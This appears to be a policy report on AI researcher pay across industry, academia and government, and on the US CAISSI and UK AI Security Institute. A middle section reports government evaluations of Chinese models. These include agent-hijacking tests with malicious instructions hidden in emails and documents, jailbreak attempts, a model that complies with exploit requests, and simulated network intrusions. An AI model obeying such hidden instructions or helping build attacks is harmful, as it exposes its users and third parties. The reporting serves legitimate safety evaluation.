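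Sanders and Schneier also worry about losing independent criticism, which may be the most serious loss for governments. An agency with few researchers of its own can learn a lot from published papers, and can ask a professor for a second opinion on a developer's claims. Both become harder to get as academics move to companies. A professor with a dual appointment can still give advice, and may know far more about current models than a full-time academic, but has a financial interest in one of the companies involved.

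### Departures since 2021

None of the counts of departures covers the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gofman and Jin's count ends in 2018, and the payroll data end in 2021. The Computing Research Association found fewer tenure-track faculty at every rank in 2025, which could reflect more departures for companies, but also retirements or slower hiring.

The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. Naomi Saphra, who was about to start as an assistant professor at Boston University, told The Information that when choosing doctoral students she would consider how likely each was to leave early for a company. Akcigit and colleagues mention that Douglas Hanley, a former doctoral student of one of them, recently gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI start-up.

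Two of the best-known academics who joined companies in the 2010s have since moved again. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, returned to Stanford, and co-founded the company World Labs in 2024. Yann LeCun became the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory while remaining a professor at New York University, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a start-up. A yearly transition rate would record each researcher's first move but miss most of the later ones.

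## Pay in companies, universities and the civil service

Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics who left for companies between 2004 and 2018 were earning 63 percent more three years after the move than they would have if their pay had followed that of academics who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23 percent.

The typical raise was fairly small in dollars. The study's baseline figures imply that those who left had been earning about $57,000 a year, so a 63 percent gain came to about $36,000. Those who moved between universities had been earning about $90,000. Many of those who left were probably doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

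The much larger gaps are at the top of the field. Like the figures above, those in this table are in 2015 dollars.

| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | +226% |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | +119% |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | +1% |

The pay gap between industry and academia at the 99th percentile grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The 99th percentile is the lowest pay in the top 1 percent, so the average within that group is higher.

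The industry figure is also too low because payroll records count shares only when they "vest" (when the employee gains full ownership) and stock options only when the employee uses them. The records leave out any later rise in the value of the shares. If someone's shares were worth $300,000 when they vested and $2 million when sold, the records include only the $300,000.

Average pay rose much less than top pay. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the average in industry rose from $120,000 to $158,000 for men and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. In academia it fell slightly, from $99,000 to $93,000 for men and from $79,000 to $77,000 for women.

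The academic decline looks worse in the year-by-year figures. Average pay rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, but fell by 22 percent after adjusting for inflation. Universities probably didn't cut anyone's salary by that much, since average faculty pay across all subjects fell by less than 1 percent. More likely, students and adjuncts, who earn less than professors, became a larger share of the group, which would lower the average even if professors' salaries stayed the same.

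### Frontier developers since 2025

The payroll data stop in 2021, so the evidence on pay at frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026 comes from company projections, self-reported salaries and press reports of offers.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). TechSpot reported that, after adjusting for inflation, the average per employee was seven times what Google reported for 2003, the year before it went public, and 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they went public.

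According to Quartz, the OpenAI figure comes from financial projections the company shared with investors, not audited results. It is an average across all employees, including lawyers and recruiters, and a few enormous grants could pull it far above what the median employee got. But it excludes salaries. It also relies on an estimate of the shares' value, since OpenAI was not publicly traded in 2025.

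Estimates for individual jobs are lower. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) cites a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, based on Levels.fyi, where employees post their own pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* puts pay at AI companies at about twice the limit on most federal salaries for new PhDs and at least five times the limit for senior researchers. At the 2025 limit of $195,200, that is about $390,000 and at least $976,000. Both publications argue for more government spending on AI talent, which is a reason to choose high figures, but the numbers are plausible given the payroll data.

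Press reports give higher figures. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that PhDs in corporate research can make as much as $775,000, five times the average professor's salary of $155,000. One doctoral student at the University of Chicago, with no professional experience, dropped out to take a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Hedge funds were offering some new graduates more than $1 million before AI companies started to bid this high.

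In the most famous offer, Meta reportedly promised a young researcher about $250 million over four years in 2025. That is about $62.5 million a year, more than 40 times OpenAI's average stock award. The offer is an outlier, made by one company to one person during a hiring race. Mahmood mentions another Meta package of up to $1.5 billion but doesn't give the number of years, so it can't be converted into annual pay.

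Job offers are a poor guide to what researchers earn because reporters hear about the largest ones, some candidates decline them, and people who accept may leave before all their shares vest.

### What governments pay

Most US federal employees, including nearly all technical staff, are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with 15 grades. In 2025 the top grade, GS-15, paid up to $195,200 in Washington. Agencies can add bonuses worth up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. But salary and bonuses together normally can't exceed $250,600, the highest rate on the separate scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, so someone at the GS-15 maximum could get at most $55,400 more. A small number of senior scientific posts outside the General Schedule paid up to $225,700 in 2025.

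Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more freedom over pay than most of the British civil service. Its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closed in September 2026, lists pay of £65,000 to £145,000. The maximum, at Level 7, combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level.

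The allowance tops up base salary to a fixed total. In its June 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, the AI Security Institute had offered the same £145,000 at Level 7, but with a base £3,080 lower. When the base later rose, the allowance fell by the same amount, so staff gained only about £890 a year in pension contributions. The institute expected to fill the June posts at Level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates, so a typical recruit earns less than £145,000.

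Even so, UK AISI pays well for a British public research body. For comparison, in October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for its *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* post.

The next table converts these figures to yearly amounts and divides them by the GS-15 maximum. It uses an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound and raises the payroll figures by 35 percent, roughly the rise in US consumer prices between June 2015 and June 2025.

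| Position | Pay for one year | Multiple of GS-15 maximum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Level 4 | $113,000–$126,000 | 0.6 | Job advertisement |
| Average professor | $155,000 | 0.8 | Press report |
| UK AISI, Level 7 | $193,000 | 1.0 | Job advertisement |
| US civil servant, GS-15 maximum | $195,200 | 1.0 | Official scale |
| US federal ceiling with bonuses | $250,600 | 1.3 | Official scale |
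| New PhD at an AI company | $390,000 | 2.0 | Advocacy group's estimate |
| Median engineer at an AI company | Over $500,000 | 2.6 | Self-reported |
| Academia, top 1% in 2021 | $530,000 | 2.7 | Payroll records |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | $976,000 or more | 5.0 | Advocacy group's estimate |
| OpenAI average, stock only | $1,500,000 | 7.7 | Company projection |
| Industry, top 1% in 2021 | $2,620,000 | 13 | Payroll records |
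| Meta's reported offer | $62,500,000 | 320 | Press report |

The highest-paid AI researchers earn less in the US government than in universities or companies. In 2021, the top 10 percent of academic AI researchers earned at least about $251,000, after the same adjustment for inflation. That is almost exactly the federal ceiling, the most the government can normally pay anyone.

Federal pay is more competitive for ordinary researchers. Industry pay for 2011–2021 averaged about $214,000 for men and $153,000 for women in 2025 dollars, and an agency could match or come close to both. But those averages include many employers that don't build frontier models. To hire from OpenAI or Google, an agency has to compete with the pay in the bottom half of the table.

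### Ways around the normal rules

Several laws let US agencies avoid parts of this system. Most speed up hiring or allow temporary arrangements, and few allow much higher pay.

Federal agencies normally have to rank job candidates under rigid rules. OPM has approved *direct-hire authority* for technical AI jobs through 2028, which lets agencies skip most of that process. Agencies can also recruit a particular person through the *excepted service*, a group of jobs outside the normal hiring process, but neither route raises the pay ceiling. According to Mahmood, agencies often use direct hire for AI jobs, but finding suitable candidates is harder than selecting among them.

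Secondments can avoid the pay ceiling because someone else pays part of the salary. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, and share the cost with them. The act doesn't cover companies, where most of the people who have built frontier models work. The Defense Department has had an exchange program with companies since a 2017 law, but civilian agencies can't use it. Mahmood proposes extending the program to them, which would create a conflict of interest if a developer's employee helped to test that developer's model.

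The Defense Department can also hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" and pay them above the normal range for similar jobs. Mahmood wants Congress to let other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on the same terms. OPM could raise pay without a new law by giving some AI jobs "critical position pay", which can exceed $250,600.

The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, is the largest of the new programs. It is meant to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years, and it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is encouraging, but expressing interest takes a few minutes and isn't a commitment. The jobs are also for technologists in general rather than AI researchers. Mahmood suggests that Congress give the program $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows,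 that implies an average salary of about $150,000, which few senior researchers at frontier developers would leave their jobs for.

Part-time government work might suit elite AI researchers better. "Special government employees" can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. Mahmood proposes a reserve of these employees for the Defense Department, at a cost of $100 million for pay and security clearances.

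It is hard to say how well any of these routes has worked for AI research. Mahmood doesn't count the AI researchers hired through them, and the only result he gives for the Tech Force is the number of people interested.

A federally funded research center, which a contractor runs for the government, is not bound by civil service pay rules. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to create one for AI, and argues that it could recruit from the same pool as industry. The law would allow this, but the center would need enough money to compete on pay. The federation's example of a large center is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for salaries, buildings and computers combined, which is less than the maximum GS-15 salary. A center that paid even 100 senior researchers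 $976,000 each would spend almost $98 million on their pay alone. Recent centers have also taken about 18 months to set up.

### Is pay the main barrier?

For senior researchers at frontier developers, pay is probably the main barrier to working in government. An average OpenAI employee who spent two years in a federal job at the GS-15 maximum would give up about $2.6 million, counting only their OpenAI stock.

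Ethics rules add to the financial cost of taking a federal job. Mahmood notes that company researchers would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, as well as give up private income. A researcher who expects those shares to be worth far more in a few years may care about this rule more than about the salary, and raising the pay ceiling would do little to make up for the lost gains.

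Companies that allow publication pay roughly 20 percent less, so some researchers seem to accept less money in return for freedom. But after a 20 percent cut, a senior researcher earning $976,000 would still make $781,000, four times the GS-15 maximum. The Federation of American Scientists says many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite "drastically lower salaries", which would suggest that some will accept much larger cuts. However, it gives no numbers, and the laboratory it proposes depends on such researchers existing.

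A testing agency needs dozens or perhaps hundreds of researchers, so it doesn't have to appeal to the average one. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that this can work. It lists more than 100 technical staff, with experience at leading companies, universities and nonprofits, although the top of its pay range is about half of what a new PhD may earn at an American AI company. Comparing London salaries with Californian ones overstates the sacrifice for people who wanted to live in Britain anyway, but Google DeepMind is also in London and competes for the same researchers.

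UK AISI can offer researchers access in place of money. It advertises ample computing power and the use of several companies' models before release. Its model transparency team can also compare *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, from several companies. A researcher at OpenAI would not normally get to study Anthropic's unreleased models, and most professors can't study either company's. Someone interested mainly in how frontier models behave might accept a much lower salary for this access, but a government can offer it only if the companies cooperate.

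Pay does much less to explain why so few academics join the US government. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher would usually earn more in a federal job, and the maximum GS-15 salary is about $40,000 more than the average professor's, although new recruits rarely start at that level. Yet far more new AI PhD graduates take postdoctoral posts than government jobs.

Citizenship is one likely reason. In the payroll data, 55 percent of AI researchers in industry in 2011–2021 were born outside the United States, including 19 percent in China and 10 percent in India. Some had become citizens, so federal rules exclude a smaller share, though probably still a large one. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, says in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but it is stricter about policy and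 administrative staff. Security vetting can still be an obstacle, since the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten.

The graduates in CSET's 2020 survey cared more about professional growth and technical challenge than salary, and thought government jobs offered less of both. They might give salary more weight today, now that it differs so much between employers. But the career path after a few years in a federal agency is still less clear than the path after a postdoctoral post, which leads toward a professorship.

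Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also blames low prestige and diversity programs. His source for the low prestige of federal work is a 1955 article, and he gives no evidence that diversity programs led researchers to turn down jobs. He has better evidence about how the government treats technical staff. In 2018 its technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one, and only 47 percent of federal workers think their workplace meaningfully recognizes differences in performance.

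The government probably loses some candidates by hiring slowly, because the best ones have other offers. Sternlicht reports that when Google and Northwestern University were recruiting the same student, Google arranged for the student to talk with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin. UK AISI's June advertisement listed six stages, from a CV review to a final interview with senior leaders. The institute can complete these quickly if it schedules them close together, and each tests something that matters for the job. The US rules on ranking candidates are harder to defend, and direct-hire authority already lets agencies skip most of them for AI jobs.

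Job security, the traditional attraction of government work, is probably worth little to people who could quickly find another job. Mahmood argues that it also reduces hiring, because agencies that can't easily dismiss people are reluctant to take them on.

Keeping researchers may be harder than attracting them. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as research director. Neither still holds that post, and in autumn 2026 UK AISI's *Current openings* page included a call for expressions of interest in the research director role. Both accepted government pay when they joined, so pay was not necessarily why they stepped down. But the longer researchers stay at such an institute, the more they learn about several companies' models, which should make those companies willing to pay more for them.

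## The US government's AI testing center

The US government's main center for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It can't compel companies to submit their models. Congress gives it about $10 million a year, roughly what seven average OpenAI employees received in stock in 2025.

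### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines. The institute also ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart.

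In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* treats the removal of "safety" from the name as a sign that the Trump administration wanted lighter rules. The center still tested for dangerous abilities, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus. The bigger change was a new interest in foreign competition. The center now compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, and argues abroad against regulations that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

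The center got its third name in 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). It was still publishing as CAISI in July and had become CAISSI by September 30. Only the wording seems to have changed. NIST described nearly the same duties in 2025, when it published the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek, but used "AI" where the current description uses "SI".

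The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, gave the center seventeen tasks. They include the science of measuring AI, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. This is a long list for a small unit, because testing models for hacking ability takes different skills from negotiating international standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to have more money, points out that the plan recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them.

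Agreements with developers are voluntary too. The center works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, and tests some of their models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted a web page about a testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and never explained why. The deletion left outsiders unsure which companies had promised what, though it didn't necessarily end the agreement. The early access that the June 2026 executive order set up is also voluntary.

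Companies give the center access that ordinary customers can't get. In July 2026 it tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off, which makes it much easier to measure what a model can do. But a developer that disliked the results could refuse its next request for access.

### Six teams, none of them hiring

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, describes six teams.

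| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks that trick or take over AI agents |
| Applied Systems | How models perform in real workplaces, and whether tests measure what they should |
| Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological abilities |
| Cyber | Finding software flaws and building attacks that use them |
| Frontier Assessment | Overall abilities of American and foreign models, including pre-deployment evaluation |
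| Partnerships | Agreements with developers, guidelines and standards |

Every team is listed as not hiring. Applied Systems can still take visiting researchers through a National Academies research associateship program, which has application rounds in February and August.

The center employs only US citizens and has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office is near OpenAI and Anthropic, but the center can't hire the many researchers in American industry who aren't US citizens. A citizenship rule is easy to defend for people who handle intelligence, but harder to defend for the center's evaluations, which NIST describes as unclassified. However, staff also work closely with national security agencies.

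NIST describes the teams as small but doesn't give a headcount. Unofficial listings put the staff at 20 to 30 people in 2026. No official count confirms that range, and it is unclear whether it includes contractors or people on loan.

### Budget and Congress

Reports disagree about the center's budget mostly because they count different things. Its regular appropriation was $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also received a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to one year's appropriation gives IFP's figure of about $15 million.

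The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposes $27 million for the center, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Congress would have to approve the money. Claims of $55 million probably refer to NIST's AI work as a whole.

The loan money was due to run out at the end of fiscal 2026, on September 30, the same day NIST updated the careers page. In November the Associated Press again reported the budget as $10 million a year. Losing a third of its funds could explain why the center stopped hiring, but NIST hasn't given a reason.

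Support in Congress for a larger budget is broad but has produced little money so far. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. A separate appropriations bill would have to provide the money. Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

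Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, told the committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that pay made it hard to attract testing experts, and he wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a few years in government between other jobs. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, perhaps because developers would prefer voluntary testing by one competent center in Washington to mandatory rules in many states.

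### What the money buys

IFP estimated how much money the center would need to carry out its tasks. It assumed each employee would earn the maximum GS-15 salary of $195,200 and multiplied that by 1.8 to cover benefits, facilities and other running costs. That comes to about $350,000 per person. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries.

The think tank then priced two versions of the center. The limited one, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including weapons, hacking and backdoors. It would have little time to work with industry or international partners. The full version, at $84 million, would carry out all its tasks in the Action Plan, test more models more often, and help set up a network for banks, utilities and other companies to warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

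Four groups of tasks account for $52 million of the full budget:

- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million
- monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations, $13.7 million
- sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, $10.2 million
- bringing outside expertise into government, $3.5 million

The rest pays for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, adds 10 percent to salaries for overhead, then adds 10 percent of the new total for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Applying those ratios to $52 million gives only about $74 million to $79 million, so the full estimate must include other costs or a larger support staff.

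At the same ratios, the center can afford 22 employees today with $10 million. Each employee costs about $454,000 a year ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). About $7.7 million would go to staff, $770,000 to overhead, $850,000 to contracts and $680,000 to computing.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 33 |
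| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request, fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's full center | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

The 22 people include support staff, so the center could afford about 19 or 20 technical employees, or roughly three per team. The actual number could easily be higher than this budget-based estimate. At an average salary of $150,000, the same money would pay for 28 people, and researchers on loan from other agencies might cost nothing. The unofficial range of 20 to 30 is therefore plausible, but this estimate isn't enough to confirm it.

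IFP also used $350,000 for every employee, which it admits is too much for administrators and too little for senior researchers. To hire a few people with long experience at frontier developers, a center would have to pay above the usual federal maximum and could afford fewer staff.

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because it would be right only if US federal spending were more than ten times Britain's public spending, and it is closer to four times. A figure somewhere above $300 million is more likely, which is still more than 30 times the center's budget.

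The administration could find some of the money without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that the agency can move roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the center's funding from $10 million to $84 million this way would take nearly a tenth of the movable money from NIST's other laboratories. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the center or lend it staff, but IFP doubts that such help would support even the limited version.

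### Three directors in 2026

In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The White House removed him when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited by MeriTalk.

A director's ties to a company whose models the center tests are a reasonable concern. A director can step aside from decisions about a former employer, but the center deals with only a handful of frontier developers, so that would mean missing a large part of the work. Most people who know how to build a frontier model learned it at one of those developers, so a rule against hiring their former employees would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. It isn't clear whether the White House objected to experience at any frontier developer or to Anthropic in particular.

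Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over in late April and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department didn't give a reason, but an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary".

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken that job only at the end of June, has been the center's acting director ever since. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November 8, when the Associated Press also reported that other staff had left. An acting director can keep existing projects going, but can't easily promise recruits what their jobs will look like in two years.

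### Testing GLM-5.2

Despite its size, the center has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, including the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The assessment is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17.

The center downloaded the model and ran it on rented cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that it had set the model up properly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on nine tests of ability. The scores for seven of them appear below, in percent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

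| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building software attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
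| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (high school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

PortBench is much more informative than the mathematics test, which is too easy to separate these models. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but by 36 points on PortBench, which the center built and keeps private. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and this can raise scores without making a model better at programming. The two tests also involve different kinds of work, so the larger gap doesn't prove that this happened. Still, the PortBench results cast doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because the center found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that test than the older Opus 4.6.

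To combine the tests into one score, the center used *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model will solve a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. On the center's published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that much stronger would solve the same task about 91 percent of the time. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, in this case using results from 35 models and 15 sets of tests. It can compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests.

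By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a separate hacking scale, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which makes the hacking result more convincing. The overall score is less certain because it treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at programming could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

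The center also tested whether outsiders could take control of GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. In a simulated office, testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models. This second test used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is fairly weak evidence about attacks in general.

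The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

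These safeguard results matter less for an open-weight model than for one that people can use only through a company's service, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its tendency to refuse. The center makes the same point and treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse.

The center also limited how much models could do in each test. It allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and capped the amount of text that models could process on other tests. An attacker who kept trying for longer might get further. Small differences in setup can also change the results. In a joint test published six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment, the model scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 percent in the assessment. The assessment also doesn't include a search for backdoors, although looking for them in foreign models is one of the center's duties.

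The center relied on other people's tools for much of the work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench, the hacking puzzles came from an Arizona State University platform, and many of the tests ran on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Using existing tools was sensible for a team of about 20, and is one reason they could finish in three weeks. The team's own contribution was largely the private tests, the checks of the setup, and access to American models with fewer safeguards to compare with GLM-5.2.

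### Other published work

The joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was faster and narrower. The two institutes published it on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model's weights were due to become public shortly afterward, so governments and companies had a few days' warning of its cyber capabilities before anyone could download it.

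Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it could sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network without help. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-run company. The evaluators could run only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

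CAISI had earlier evaluated several DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

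### The halt in publication and the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026, that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

The report of a halt is too strong if taken literally. NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. In October the center, the National Security Agency and other agencies issued joint guidance on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). On November 24 NIST asked for comments on draft advice about measuring *uplift*, or how much a model improves what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

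Most of these later publications, however, are guidance and don't report how particular models performed. The center helps test American models before release, but since it became CAISI in 2025, the evaluations on NIST's list have concerned Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. Developers may have insisted on confidentiality in return for early access, and some findings about hacking or biology would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't tell whether the center has found serious problems in an American model, or whether the developer fixed them.

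The Associated Press also reported that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The center officially reports to NIST's director. The AP cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. The center is especially vulnerable because it has no permanent director to resist pressure and no law that guarantees its independence. Interference would also be harder to notice if the center published fewer results.

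As supporters of the change believe, being closer to the president could also give the center more influence, and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it, and NIST isn't closely involved in most national security decisions. But the center could brief the White House without reporting to it, and by early November the closer relationship had not brought a larger budget.

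## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and no British-owned developer competes at the frontier. But the British government employs far more people to test frontier models than the US Commerce Department does. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, compared with perhaps 20 to 30 employees in total at the Commerce Department's testing center.

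### From taskforce to institute

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and that November Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

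The taskforce's first research director was Yarin Gal, a computer science tutor at Christ Church, Oxford, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute the next April. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

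The institute seems to have attracted researchers partly because senior politicians listened to it. Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute's findings could reach the top of government quickly. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. He also found that the government gave the institute more freedom as it produced results, which suggests that the early recruits made later recruitment easier.

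It also helped that the institute could hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, while the American center employs only US citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a *red team*, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

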